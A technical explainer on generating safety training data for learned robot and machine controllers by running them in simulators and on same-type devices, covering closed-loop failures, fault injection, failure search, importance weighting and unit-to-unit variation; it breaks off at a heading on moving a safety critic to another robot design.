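# Safety training data from a controller's own failures in simulators and on same-type devices

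## What learning from a controller's own failures means

Learning from a controller's own failures means running the controller where a failure does less harm, in a computer simulation or on another machine of the same design, and turning the recorded runs into training data about what is safe. The controller is a learned model, such as a neural network that reads the sensors of a robot arm, a car or a gas turbine and sends out the next command, often many times a second. Many of these models learn from examples of the job done well, so their training data contain few failures and engineers cannot tell from them where the model will go wrong. Engineers could record failures on the real machine, but a failure there can break it or injure someone.

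Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, worked with a robot arm that picks sweets out of a cluttered tray. To learn where the arm's controller fails, they needed records of the failures they wanted to prevent, so they built a simulated copy of the workspace and let the controller fail there.

### Terms

The **plant** is the physical system under control, such as a turbine, vehicle or robot arm. The **control model** is the learned model that turns observations of the plant into commands for it. Engineers also call it the controller or the policy. *Control Device For Controlling A Technical System* (Hein, Weber and colleagues, 2022), a Siemens patent application, uses "policy" and "control model" as synonyms. A **rollout** is one recorded run of the controller from a starting state to an end.

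The definition of **failure** is partly a choice. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, includes harm to people, damage to objects, the breaking of a stated constraint, and states from which the robot can no longer recover the task. Ahmed and Begum count a missed grasp, which does no harm when the object is a sweet but breaks a glass. Whoever sets up the work has to choose the conditions the controller must maintain and give each one a **safety margin**, a number that is positive while the condition holds and negative once it breaks. If a turbine must stay below 600 degrees and runs at 580, its margin is 20.

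A **simulator** is any program that predicts what the plant would do and sense after a command. A **digital twin** is a simulator fitted to a particular plant and its surroundings. A **same-type device** is another physical unit built to the same design as the plant, either on a test bench or in service.

### Why the controller has to run in closed loop

A controller works in **closed loop** when its commands depend on what it observes and each command changes the next observation. In open loop, it issues commands without using observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a theoretical paper on robot imitation, distinguishes a controller's error on the states in an expert's demonstrations from its error over a whole run in which it drives the plant itself. A controller can have a small error on the demonstrations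 and still have a large error over a run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the arithmetic. Suppose a controller picks the wrong command with probability $\epsilon$ in states that the demonstrations contain. Over $T$ steps one might expect about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. But the first mistake can take the plant to a state that the expert never visited, where the training data offer no guidance, and in the worst case the controller then errs for the rest of the run. The first mistake can fall on any of $T$ steps, with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each, and can spoil up to $T$ steps. Hence the bound

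$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a run (between 0 and 1 per step), $\hat{\pi}$ the learned controller and $\pi^*$ the expert. The bound is tight, in that problems exist where the extra cost does grow with $T^2$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the naive count is one mistake per run. The bound allows 100, which is all of them.

The extra cost depends largely on whether mistakes can be reversed. If one wrong command adds at most $u$ to the cost once the expert takes over again, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the controller itself reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. On a wide road $u$ is small, but beside a drop it can be as large as the cost of the whole remaining run.

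Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space so that a bad turn ends in a fall. A controller trained on a human's laps did not improve as they added more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the current controller drives, the expert gives the right steering for every state the kart reached, and the controller is retrained on the old and new data together. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, the kart never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The controller that imitated it often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never been in that position.

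A controller's own mistakes can be repetitive data, though. In the Mario experiment, many early runs may have recorded little except Mario stuck in one place, and letting the expert make some of the moves in early rounds raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. Both tests also took place in games, where the controller is trained and used in the same environment. DAgger also needs an expert who can name the right command in any state, whereas a safety label only has to record whether the run went wrong.

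Physical machines take commands from a continuous range, such as angles and forces, and the theoretical results for them are worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some systems the error in a run exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even for a stable plant, in which disturbances die out by themselves, as long as the expert and the imitator are both smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations alone. A controller that imitates well enough on the demonstrations will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned controller.

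These are constructed worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show that they become less severe when the controller samples commands from a learned distribution, when it issues several commands at a time, or when the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. If the plant may be unstable, a more sophisticated algorithm or controller no longer helps, though well-spread demonstrations still can. A low error on demonstrations is therefore weak evidence of how the controller will perform in a run, and how weak depends on the plant.

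Replaying recorded sensor data to a controller does not show where it would end up either, so someone has to let it drive to find out. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless-taxi company Waymo calls such replay insufficient because the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording, whatever the car now does. If the car brakes, for example, the traffic behind it does not react.

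### Its own failures and a list of hazards

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the conventional procedure in safety engineering, in which engineers identify potential hazards, assess the risk of each and put a safeguard against it. People who know the plant write the list of hazards. They can predict that a robot arm may drop things, but not the circumstances in which a particular trained network will drop them, because those depend on details of its training that nobody can identify in advance.

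The failures that Ahmed and Begum recorded are of this kind. Their controller grasped at the wrong angle, stopped short of the goal, took the wrong sweet, blocked its own camera with the gripper, or went off course after a successful pick. A careful engineer might have predicted several of these failures, but probably not the starting positions that lead to them.

A less demanding approach is to train several copies of a controller and treat disagreement between them as a warning sign. Ahmed and Begum tested this with five copies. Disagreement scored 0.525 on a measure (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong command. Their own model, trained on recorded failures, scored 0.999, though this is somewhat inflated because the test and training labels came from the same procedure. The low score for disagreement indicates that some failures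 don't affect the controller's uncertainty and show up only when the run goes wrong.

Engineers can also create failures deliberately. *FailSafe* (2025) injects errors at arbitrary steps of correct simulated runs, and an assistant model trained on the results improved three robot controllers by up to 22.6% on average on a set of manipulation tasks. Injected failures evidently provide useful information about recovery, but much less about which errors a given controller makes or how often it makes them.

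### The cycle

The work goes round in five steps, here with Ahmed and Begum's figures.

1. Run the controller in closed loop. They built the digital twin from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, then shifted objects by up to 5 cm, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and injected noise, for about 500 rollouts per task.
2. Observe, which means recording states, commands and outcomes. About 40% of the rollouts failed.
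3. Label the recorded moments as safe or unsafe, taking into account what happened later in the run.
4. Train a model on the labelled examples.
5. Check it on fresh runs, and in the end on the plant. On the real arm, under the same kinds of disturbance, the bare controller succeeded in 20 to 25% of runs. With the trained safeguard it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task.

After fifty successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence, so the last step is rarely conclusive.

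The cycle repeats in industry. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model, the Critic, that flags poor driving in records from the company's taxis. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, tests the retrained model in simulation and releases it once the company's safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Each car in the fleet is a same-type device for the others. This is Waymo's own account, and it gives no figure for how many of the flagged faults disappear after retraining.

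### What the data can train

The simplest system to train on a controller's failures is a **monitor**, which predicts failure and warns of it. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies monitors for robots that follow written instructions. Such a monitor reads the controller's internal activations, estimates the risk of failure and raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using runs recorded under familiar conditions, and it can become unreliable when the lighting, the objects or the wording of the instruction change. A monitor also doesn't determine what to do after the alarm.

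A **safety filter** replaces the command. In Ahmed and Begum's version, a **safety critic** uses the state and the proposed command to predict how close the run will come to failure. If the prediction is negative, the filter adjusts the command in small steps to improve the predicted value, and halts if ten steps are not enough. Correcting a command requires a more informative critic than issuing a warning does. A rival model in the same study detected unsafe states nearly as well (0.987), but its corrections worked only 6.9% of the time because its output was almost flat across the unsafe region and didn't indicate which way to change the command.

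The data can also change **the controller itself**. *Failing Forward* (2026) expands the training set with runs in which a failure is followed by a correction. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) train a controller by trial and error in simulation, where unsafe trials do no harm, and penalize it for each unsafe event. They warn that the simulated penalty can be lower than the real one, so they add a further penalty wherever differently tuned simulators disagree about what happens next. A retrained controller visits new states, so the old failures describe it less well and the cycle has to start again. Monitors and filters share this problem only in part. Evidence is also thinner for changing the controller. Kim and colleagues list limited evidence for safety at the stage where the controller generates its commands among the persistent gaps in their field.

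### The alternative: fixed operating limits

One industrial safeguard, a fixed module that stores the plant's known limits, needs no failure data. The Siemens application describes one for a gas turbine. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and vibration, and the learned model outputs a command, such as a change in the gas feed. The safety module checks whether that command would push an operating parameter past its limit in the present state. If it would, the module trims the command or substitutes a default. Otherwise, it passes the command on unchanged. The limits come from expert knowledge and can be stored in a configuration file.

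Limits imposed on a finished controller often make it perform poorly, so the patent application proposes training the learned model with the module already in place. The training signal passes back through the module but changes only the model. The application contains no test results. Prosecution Insights' *Control Device for Controlling a Technical System* (2026), a third-party record of the case, shows that the application was still pending in April 2026 and that the US examiner had rejected its claims.

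Bad training labels cannot corrupt fixed limits, but these limits cover only what somebody wrote down. An arm that picks up the wrong medicine may stay within every limit on speed and force. The National Academies point to ISO 21448, an international standard for a related kind of risk, in which a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

The module in the application also evaluates only one command in one state at a time, but many failures take longer to develop. Ahmed and Begum studied "deceptive" moments, when the momentary safety score was fine but the run later failed. At those moments, a critic trained on whole runs separated safe from unsafe about three times as well as the momentary score did. Control theory has methods for computing limits that look ahead, but they need equations for how the plant moves, which are seldom available for a controller that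 works from camera images. Hein and colleagues add a check that lets the module reject commands in states where training data are sparse. This helps in unfamiliar situations, but controllers trained by imitation also fail in familiar ones.

Developers can combine fixed limits with learned safeguards. Waymo, for example, trains its driving model on flagged behaviour and also runs a separate layer on the car that checks each planned path against physical constraints and traffic law.

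### Cheap failures or real ones

Choosing the source of the failures is harder. The Siemens application lists a simulation and a similar machine as possible data sources, as though they were interchangeable. Engineers can generate as many simulated failures as they like at almost no cost, including crashes that no one would stage on a real machine. But an inaccurate simulator produces wrong labels. Some will be **false unsafe** labels, which mark safe behavior as unsafe and make a safeguard interfere unnecessarily. Others will be **false safe** labels, which mark real failures as safe, and a filter trained on them will let dangerous commands through.

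Failures on a same-type device occur under real physics, but they are few because each takes time and may require a repair, and a well-built machine rarely fails in ordinary service. Waymo, with tens of billions of simulated miles, still says that simulation cannot replace driving without a human in the car. On a far smaller scale, Ahmed and Begum's twin reproduced how the arm moves but not the physics of contact between gripper and object. They report that the twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real arm.

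## Running the controller in a simulator and provoking failures

A simulated run is informative only if the controller receives the same signals as it would on the plant and its commands have the same effects. Engineers therefore connect the controller to the simulator this way before they look for failures.

### Connecting the controller

The simulator has to supply every sensor signal that the controller expects, in the same units, order and resolution. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot controllers in simulation. One reads three colour camera streams and 14 joint readings, and the other also needs a written instruction. Such details are often poorly documented. *vla-eval* (2026), a tool that connects learned robot controllers to 14 simulated test suites, was built partly because adding a suite meant reverse-engineering undocumented processing steps.

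A faulty interface between a controller and a simulator can make a good controller fail. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran the same trained controller in two simulators, and it succeeded in 97.65% of runs in one and in none of 68 scenarios in the other. Kim concludes that a good score in one simulator does not predict performance elsewhere. That may be right, but all seven learned controllers in the study scored zero in the second simulator, and a wrong camera angle or command scale would produce the same result. One way to rule out such an error is to replay the commands from a successful real run and check whether the simulated plant makes the same movements.

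The timing of the controller's commands matters as much as their content. In Kim's setup the simulator computes the physics 60 times a second and the controller issues 20 commands a second, so each command covers three physics steps. Many simulators also stop the clock while the controller computes, whereas a real arm keeps moving. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 cm during a 0.2-second delay before the command takes effect. Engineers can add this delay to the simulation, but they have to measure it on the real system first.

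The simulated motors need the same limits on force, speed and range as the real ones. Even within those limits, a real arm does not move exactly as commanded. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between commanded and executed motion on two arms of the same model. In normalised units, the difference averaged 32.9% on a new arm and 35.0% on one used for a year.

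Finally, each run needs a starting state and a stopping rule. Kim ends a run when the object rests within 3 cm of its target, when the gripper closes on nothing, when the object drops, when the arm touches something else, or after 15 seconds. Such rules are typical. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an analysis of simulated robot tests, finds that these tests judge success by checking the simulator's internal state against fixed thresholds. For safety data, the stopping rule must be chosen carefully, because a run that ends as soon as a glass stands on the shelf won't record the glass falling a second later.

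### What each kind of simulator leaves out

A **physics engine** computes motion from masses, joints, friction and contact forces. Engineers can read every position and force from it and run many copies at once. But it simplifies contact, and its rendered images differ from real camera images. Its simulated robot also follows commands more accurately than a real one unless someone adds wear, play in the gears and flexible joints.

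**Scenes reconstructed from photographs**, like Ahmed and Begum's twin, give the controller images close to those on site. *SEES* (2026), a proposal for robots that learn from their failures, points to SplatSim, RoboGSim and RE3SIM, three systems that combine a visual reconstruction with a physics engine. But photographs don't show how heavy, slippery or soft an object is, so engineers have to measure or guess these values.

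In a **hardware-in-the-loop rig**, the real control computer exchanges signals with a simulated plant, sometimes through real motors or valves. A turbine's computer might receive simulated temperatures through its ordinary inputs and move a real fuel valve in response. The rig reproduces processing time, signal delays and the behaviour of the connected parts. The rest of the plant is still simulated, so any error in the combustion model remains. The rig also has to run in real time, and every additional copy needs its own hardware.

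The choice of simulator depends on which failures engineers want to provoke. A reconstructed scene works well for finding cases where the controller mistakes one object for another, and a rig for cases where it reacts too late. For large numbers of runs, engineers usually need a physics engine or a simulator learned from recorded data. The learned simulator can be faster, but it has errors of its own.

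### Why ordinary runs yield too few failures

If a controller fails once in 1,000 runs, engineers need about 200,000 runs to collect 200 failures for training. At 100 seconds per run, this takes about 231 days on one simulator running at real-time speed, or about 5.6 hours on 1,000 such simulators in parallel.

Actual simulators can be even faster. Kim completed 30,000 short runs in under 14 hours on a single graphics card, less than two seconds each, and *vla-eval* cut one test suite from 14 hours to 18 minutes by running its tests in parallel. Even at such speeds, if only one run in a million fails, the same 1,000 simulators again need 231 days.

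Not every controller needs such effort. About 40% of Ahmed and Begum's disturbed rollouts failed. A shortage of failures becomes a serious problem as a controller improves, and the similarity of ordinary runs makes it worse. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into commands, reports success rates of 97 to 99% for recent models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Results from two independent test suites that change the conditions of those tasks both indicate that such scores overstate robustness. More runs under the standard conditions would mostly add similar successes.

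### Varying the conditions

The simplest way to get more failures is to vary the starting states and the physical parameters. Kim varied eight parameters for a simulated arm that picks up an object and puts it down: friction, mass, centre of gravity, size, shape, placement, joint error and the number of obstacles. The continuous parameters were chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the runs evenly by dividing each range into as many slices as there are runs and sampling once from each slice. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 runs. Another arm, with a suction gripper and fewer varied parameters, succeeded in 74.3% of its 10,000 runs.

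Kim then ran the first arm another 10,000 times in the range of conditions where it had succeeded 30 to 70% of the time. The share of failures fell from 67% to 36%, but that was acceptable because the purpose was to locate the boundary between success and failure. His fitted boundary for friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms is

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}.$$

By this formula, a half-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56 for a 50% chance of success, and a one-kilogram object needs about 0.82.

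The benefit of the second stage is less clear. A model that predicts failure from the conditions had an AUROC of 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both, but this gain is small and the two scores come from different sets of runs. The controller was also a fixed script, so the boundary is evidence about the sampling method rather than about learned controllers. A learned controller may fail in scattered places that no smooth curve describes.

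### Injecting faults

Engineers can also introduce faults on purpose, and the closer a fault is introduced to its physical cause, the more realistic its effect. Worn gears, for example, have play (backlash), so when a joint reverses direction, the motor turns through a small angle before the arm follows. The resulting error depends on the recent motion, and its effect at the gripper depends on the arm's pose. Random noise added to the final command doesn't reproduce either dependence.

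Lee and colleagues injected backlash, friction, flexibility and badly balanced loads at the individual joints of a simulated arm. Across seven scenarios of wear, heat and payload, one controller's average success rate fell from 97.0% to 49.1%, and another's fell from 91.1% to 41.7%. Training with random noise on the commands barely helped the first controller, which rose to 51.0%, and the second fell further, to 39.8%.

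They also compared the payload scenario with a real arm carrying 1 kg of weights. After they adjusted the model to that arm, it matched the arm's deviations better than random noise did. The model can evidently reproduce this kind of error, but a fit to one arm is weak evidence that it would predict the error on another. The comparison also did not cover wear or heat.

Other researchers vary the timing and source of the fault. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) gives each faulty training run of a robot hand a random fault type, joint, severity and starting time. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) stresses the motors through temperature, current and voltage, and includes tests on a physical arm.

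Tian and colleagues extended fault injection beyond the machine itself. They defined eight faults:

- hiding the target object from the cameras
- leaving the target out of the instruction
- swapping two objects or arms in the instruction
- moving an object
- changing its friction
- overriding a gripper command
- delaying one arm
- mistiming the release when one arm hands a block to the other

They applied these to two controllers on six tasks in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0 and produced 14,728 records, including controls, replays and rejected attempts. For every run, their software separately checked whether the fault had taken effect, whether the robot had broken a safety rule, and whether it had completed the task.

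The first experiment included 200 runs of each fault, 1,600 in total. Of these, 699 (43.7%) broke a safety rule, 531 encountered the intended hazard without breaking a rule, and 370 failed the task with no safety violation. Exact replays reproduced the behaviour in every case.

However, five of the eight faults each led to 67 or 68 violations in 200 runs. Counts this similar may mean that the task and the controller mattered more than the fault. The fault-free controls can't settle this, because under the study's definitions a run counts as a safety failure only if it contains an injected hazard. A control therefore scores zero however dangerously the robot moves. Mistimed handovers broke a rule in all 200 runs, but an early release is very nearly the violation itself, so this result reveals little about the controller.

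Another experiment compared ways of choosing the tests, with 600 attempts for each.

| Choice of tests | Valid tests | Broke a safety rule | Combinations tried, of 74 | Distinct failure behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST's systematic selection | 515 | 182 (35.3%) | 74 | 27 |
| Random choice among permitted faults | 546 | 197 (36.1%) | 59–63 | 39 |
| First applicable rule | 600 | 248 (41.3%) | 12 | 8 |

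The systematic method covered every combination of task, controller and fault. Random choice found more kinds of failure, so it was at least as good for collecting varied training data. The fixed rule had the highest failure rate but the least variety, so the failure rate is a poor measure of a test method.

Across the three methods, 281 runs completed the task but broke a safety rule. In one of these runs, the altered instruction told the robot to place the plate on the container instead of the container on the plate. The robot released an object in the wrong position early in the run and later met the conditions for success. If only the final outcome had been recorded, this run would have been labelled safe.

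Tian and colleagues did not check any of these results on hardware. They acknowledge that contact forces, sensing, timing and the consequences of a failure can all differ from those in simulation.

### From a list of hazards to simulated scenes

Engineers can start from the people and things a machine can harm, rather than from the parts of it that can break. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes five steps for doing this. Engineers list everything that needs protection, then how each item could be exposed to harm, then the chains of events that could lead to that harm. They then build each scenario in a simulator, with many variations and automatic labels, and train a model on the resulting data.

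In the example, a robot in a kindergarten has to place objects at least 10 cm from the table edge, because a child who runs into the table may knock a can off it and falling objects may hurt children. The simulator varies the table size, can weight and lighting, and labels each placement by its distance from the edge. The trained model should recognise table edges and override a placement that is too close to one.

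This proposal has one worked illustration and no experiments, so it offers no evidence that a robot trained this way would cause fewer accidents. The labels have the advantage of depending on a distance, which a simulator computes reliably even when its contact physics is wrong, but that distance doesn't show whether the can would fall. As with any list of hazards, engineers would still have to run the controller in these scenes to learn which hazards it causes.

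### Searching for failures

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures occur. For all three, the search treats the controller as a black box, so it only needs to run the controller and observe the result.

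Let $x$ stand for the disturbances in a run, such as the pushes a robot receives, and $p(x)$ for their probability in normal operation. Let $c(x)$ be the lowest safety margin during the run, so the run fails if $c(x) < 0$. The **cross-entropy method** searches for a second distribution, $q(x;\theta)$, that produces failures often. Its parameters $\theta$ might be the average strength and direction of the pushes.

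1. Choose $\theta_0$ so that $q$ starts close to $p$.
2. Draw $N$ disturbances from $q(x;\theta_k)$ and run the controller with each.
3. Sort the runs by $c(x)$ and set a threshold $\epsilon_k$ so that a chosen fraction of them, often between 1% and 20%, falls below it. If this threshold is negative, use zero.
4. Find the parameters that best fit the runs below the threshold, each weighted by $p/q$:

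$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{c(x_i) < \epsilon_k\}\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i;\theta_k)}\, \log q(x_i;\theta).$$

5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold has reached zero and $\theta$ has settled.

For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, step 4 sets the new mean to the weighted average of the selected disturbances. Suppose the pushes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot falls over when a push exceeds 3. This happens in 0.135% of ordinary runs, or about one in 740. With a fraction of 10% and a large sample, the first round selects all pushes above 1.28, and their average is 1.75. Pushes drawn around 1.75 make the robot fall in 10.7% of runs, which is more than the 10% fraction, so the threshold is now zero. The weighted average of the pushes that caused a fall is 3.28, and after this second update the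 robot falls in 61% of runs.

**Bayesian optimisation** is useful when only a limited number of runs is practical, as on a hardware-in-the-loop rig. It fits a statistical model that predicts the safety margin for untested conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next run tests the conditions expected to improve most on the lowest margin found so far, or those with the most uncertain prediction, and the result updates the model. The usual models become impractical with many parameters or many runs.

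**Adaptive stress testing** searches for the most likely failure. In one version, a second learned model picks a disturbance at every time step. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. A failure that needs a single one-in-1,000 push gets a reward of −6.9, and a failure that needs three one-in-20 pushes gets −9.0, so the search favors the single push. Some versions need the simulator's state at every step, which large simulation programs do not always make available. The cross-entropy method needs only the final score.

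Testers can also use failures from earlier versions of the controller to decide where to test the finished one. A half-trained controller fails more often, and often in ways related to the finished controller's failures. Corso and colleagues describe this as a way to learn which disturbances are dangerous before the finished controller has produced enough failures of its own.

Searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out, and 200 near-copies of one fall teach a model little more than the first. Engineers can restart the search from different points or reward it for covering new conditions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead estimates the whole distribution of failures,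 which also yields individual failures and the most likely one. All of these methods can still find failures caused by simulator errors, because an object that slips only because the simulated friction is wrong also gives a low margin.

### Correcting the frequencies

Once engineers provoke failures, the share of failures in their data no longer reflects real operation. Suppose a floor is wet during 1% of a robot's working time, but engineers make it wet in half of 1,000 test runs. The robot falls in 100 of the 500 wet runs and in one of the 500 dry ones. The raw failure rate is 10.1%, which is far too high for normal operation. The correction gives each run an **importance weight**, which is the probability of its conditions in operation divided by their probability in the tests:

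$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\, \mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ failed}\}.$$

A wet run has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and a dry run $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. The estimated failure rate is $(100 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 1.98)/1000$, or about 0.4%.

The single dry failure contributes as much to this figure as all 100 wet ones. Without it the estimate would be 0.2%, and with one more dry failure it would be 0.6%. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the 101 failures are equivalent to about four equally weighted ones.

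Weights become unstable when the tests rarely include conditions that cause failures in operation. In the earlier example, suppose the robot also falls when a push from the other side exceeds 3. This doubles the true failure rate, but the search now concentrates on pushes around +3.28 and will almost never try one of −3, so the estimate misses half of the failures. If such a push came up, its weight would be about four million, and the estimated failure probability from 1,000 runs would exceed 4,000.

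Corso and colleagues describe two remedies: changing the test distribution where weights are large, and combining the weighted estimate with one from ordinary runs. A simple precaution is to draw a fixed share of the tests from normal operation. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

The calculation also requires $p(x)$, which is often unknown. A cleaning company may know how often its floors are wet, but hardly anyone knows how often a gripper will release too early. Without $p(x)$, the provoked runs are still examples of unsafe behavior, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The weights also correct only the frequencies, so they can't recover a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as when the simulated robot stays upright where the real one would fall.

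Engineers should therefore record with each run how its conditions were drawn, and keep a separate test set with a fixed mix of conditions. *Residual Fault Adaptation*, a study of robot hands, uses a test set whose mix of faults stays the same while the frequency of each fault changes during training.

### Keeping near misses and surviving runs

The runs without failures are worth keeping along with the failures. A model trained only on the 100 falls on wet floors could learn that wet floors always cause falls, even though the robot stayed upright in 400 of the 500 wet runs. The 531 runs in which Tian and colleagues' robots met the hazard and broke no rule are useful for the same reason, as are the runs without faults that the robot-hand study keeps in its training data. Runs without failures are also needed to estimate a failure rate, because the formula divides by the total number of runs.

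Near misses are more informative than other successes because they lie close to the boundary between success and failure. Searches also depend on them. In the first round of the cross-entropy example, 1,000 runs would contain only one or two failures, so nearly all of the runs that guide the search are near misses.

Simulated runs that succeed by a small margin are the most likely to be wrongly labeled safe. If an arm clears a glass by 2 mm in a simulator whose positions can be off by 5 mm, the real arm may hit the glass. Engineers who store the smallest margin of each run can find such cases later and test them on a physical machine. If they record only that a run succeeded, they can't pick out these cases from thousands of correctly labeled runs.

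## Running the controller on a physical device of the same type

Only a physical run can show whether an arm that barely clears a glass in simulation would hit a real one. Engineers use another machine of the same design to avoid damaging the one the controller is meant to operate.

A real device has friction, contact, wear and sensor noise, so nobody has to model them. When a gripper closes on a bag of rice, the bag folds and slips as it would on the plant, whereas a physics engine has to approximate the bag with simpler shapes.

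Running the controller on a physical device also exposes it to real delays. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) simulates a safety filter that checks a robot's commands 25 times a second, which allows 40 milliseconds per check. Each check takes 73 milliseconds on the graphics card they used, so the command would come late on a physical arm.

The disadvantage of physical runs is the time they take. At 100 seconds per run, a device operating continuously completes 864 runs a day, so a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs will average less than one failure a day. It therefore makes sense to use physical runs to test conditions where simulated runs failed or nearly failed.

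### Test units, slowed units and units in service

A dedicated test unit is kept in a laboratory or behind a fence, where a failure damages only the machine and its props. Engineers can add force sensors that the deployed machine lacks and replace glasses with plastic cups. But a test unit is often newer and better maintained than a machine that has worked for years, and a plastic cup doesn't slide or break like a glass.

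Engineers can also run a unit at reduced speed or power. At a quarter of its normal speed, an arm hits an obstacle with a sixteenth of the energy, but the accelerations along the same path also fall to a sixteenth, which can hide failures. For example, if an arm carries a glass on a tray with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the glass starts to slide when the acceleration exceeds about 2.9 m/s². A movement that peaks at 8 m/s² at full speed will make it slide, but at quarter speed the peak is 0.5 m/s² and the glass stays in place. A safe label from the slow run would be wrong at full speed. Slow runs are better evidence about errors that don't depend on speed, such as reaching for the wrong object.

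Units already in service supply logs at little extra cost, and a fleet's owner can pool them. The failures occur under real conditions, but they also cause real harm, and people often step in before a failure is complete.

### How alike two units have to be

Two machines with the same model name can respond differently to the same command. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, recorded a 180-step movement on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, then replayed the commands on that arm and on another of the same model. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on the other. The researchers suggest that wear, manufacturing differences and setup details such as cable tension may have caused the difference, but they did not separate these causes.

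A controller can't correct itself during a replay, so they also tested a learned controller that moves a box from the floor to a desk. After learning from 50 demonstrations on the first arm, it succeeded in 98% of runs on that arm and 18% on the second.

Their remedy was to train the controller to predict how far the gripper should move, $\Delta p$, instead of which command to send. A simple formula, fitted separately to each arm, then converts this movement into a command:

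$$\hat{u} = W \Delta p + b.$$

Fitting $W$ and $b$ takes less than a minute and uses ten short random movements. The software keeps adjusting $W$ and $b$ during each run. With this change, the success rate on the second arm was 84%.

The two arms that Lee, Baek and colleagues compared seemed to have much more similar execution errors. But errors of similar average size can be in different directions, and two pairs of arms are too few to show how much units of one model usually vary.

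Engineers who plan to reuse safety labels on another unit should record the arm's movement as well as the controller's command. The same 4 cm command may produce different movements on different arms, whereas "the gripper moved 3 cm towards the glass" describes the same event on any arm.

A model name is therefore a poor definition of "same type". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control for machines, proposes that engineers validate a "compatible configuration" instead. In its example of a fleet of robots that open vials, the configuration includes the controller's weights, input processing, command scaling, low-level control code, firmware and supported hardware revisions. Each robot also needs its own checked calibration of camera, tool and force sensor, because engineers can't copy these values from one robot to another.

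Any of the following differences can turn a safe label into a false safe.

| Difference | How a run that was safe on the test unit can fail on the plant |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing tolerance | A joint bends slightly more under load, and the arm dips into a glass that the test unit cleared |
| Wear | Smooth fingertips lose their hold on an object |
| Calibration | A camera sits 1 cm from its recorded position, and the gripper closes on the rim of the glass |
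| Firmware | An older version brakes half as hard, so an arm moving at 1 m/s stops in 20 cm instead of 10 |
| Payload | A heavier tool carries the arm past its stopping point |
| Site | A wheeled robot skids on a smoother floor |

Even small calibration errors can matter. *Shadow* (2025), a study of moving controllers between robot arms, added random errors to the recorded camera position on a real arm. Success in a task with a mug fell from 98% to 64% with errors of typically 1 cm and 5 degrees, and to 20% with errors of typically 2 cm and 10 degrees. The method uses the camera position to mask the robot in the image, so it is probably more sensitive to these errors than most.

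A difference between two units is more likely to change a run's label when the run has a small safety margin. On the two Franka arms, the replay errors differed by about 26 mm. A run that passes a glass at 10 cm would probably be safe on both arms, but a run that passes at 2 cm might be safe on only one. Engineers can replay the same movements on their own units, measure the difference, and withhold the safe label from any run whose margin is smaller than that difference.

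### Moving a safety critic to another robot design

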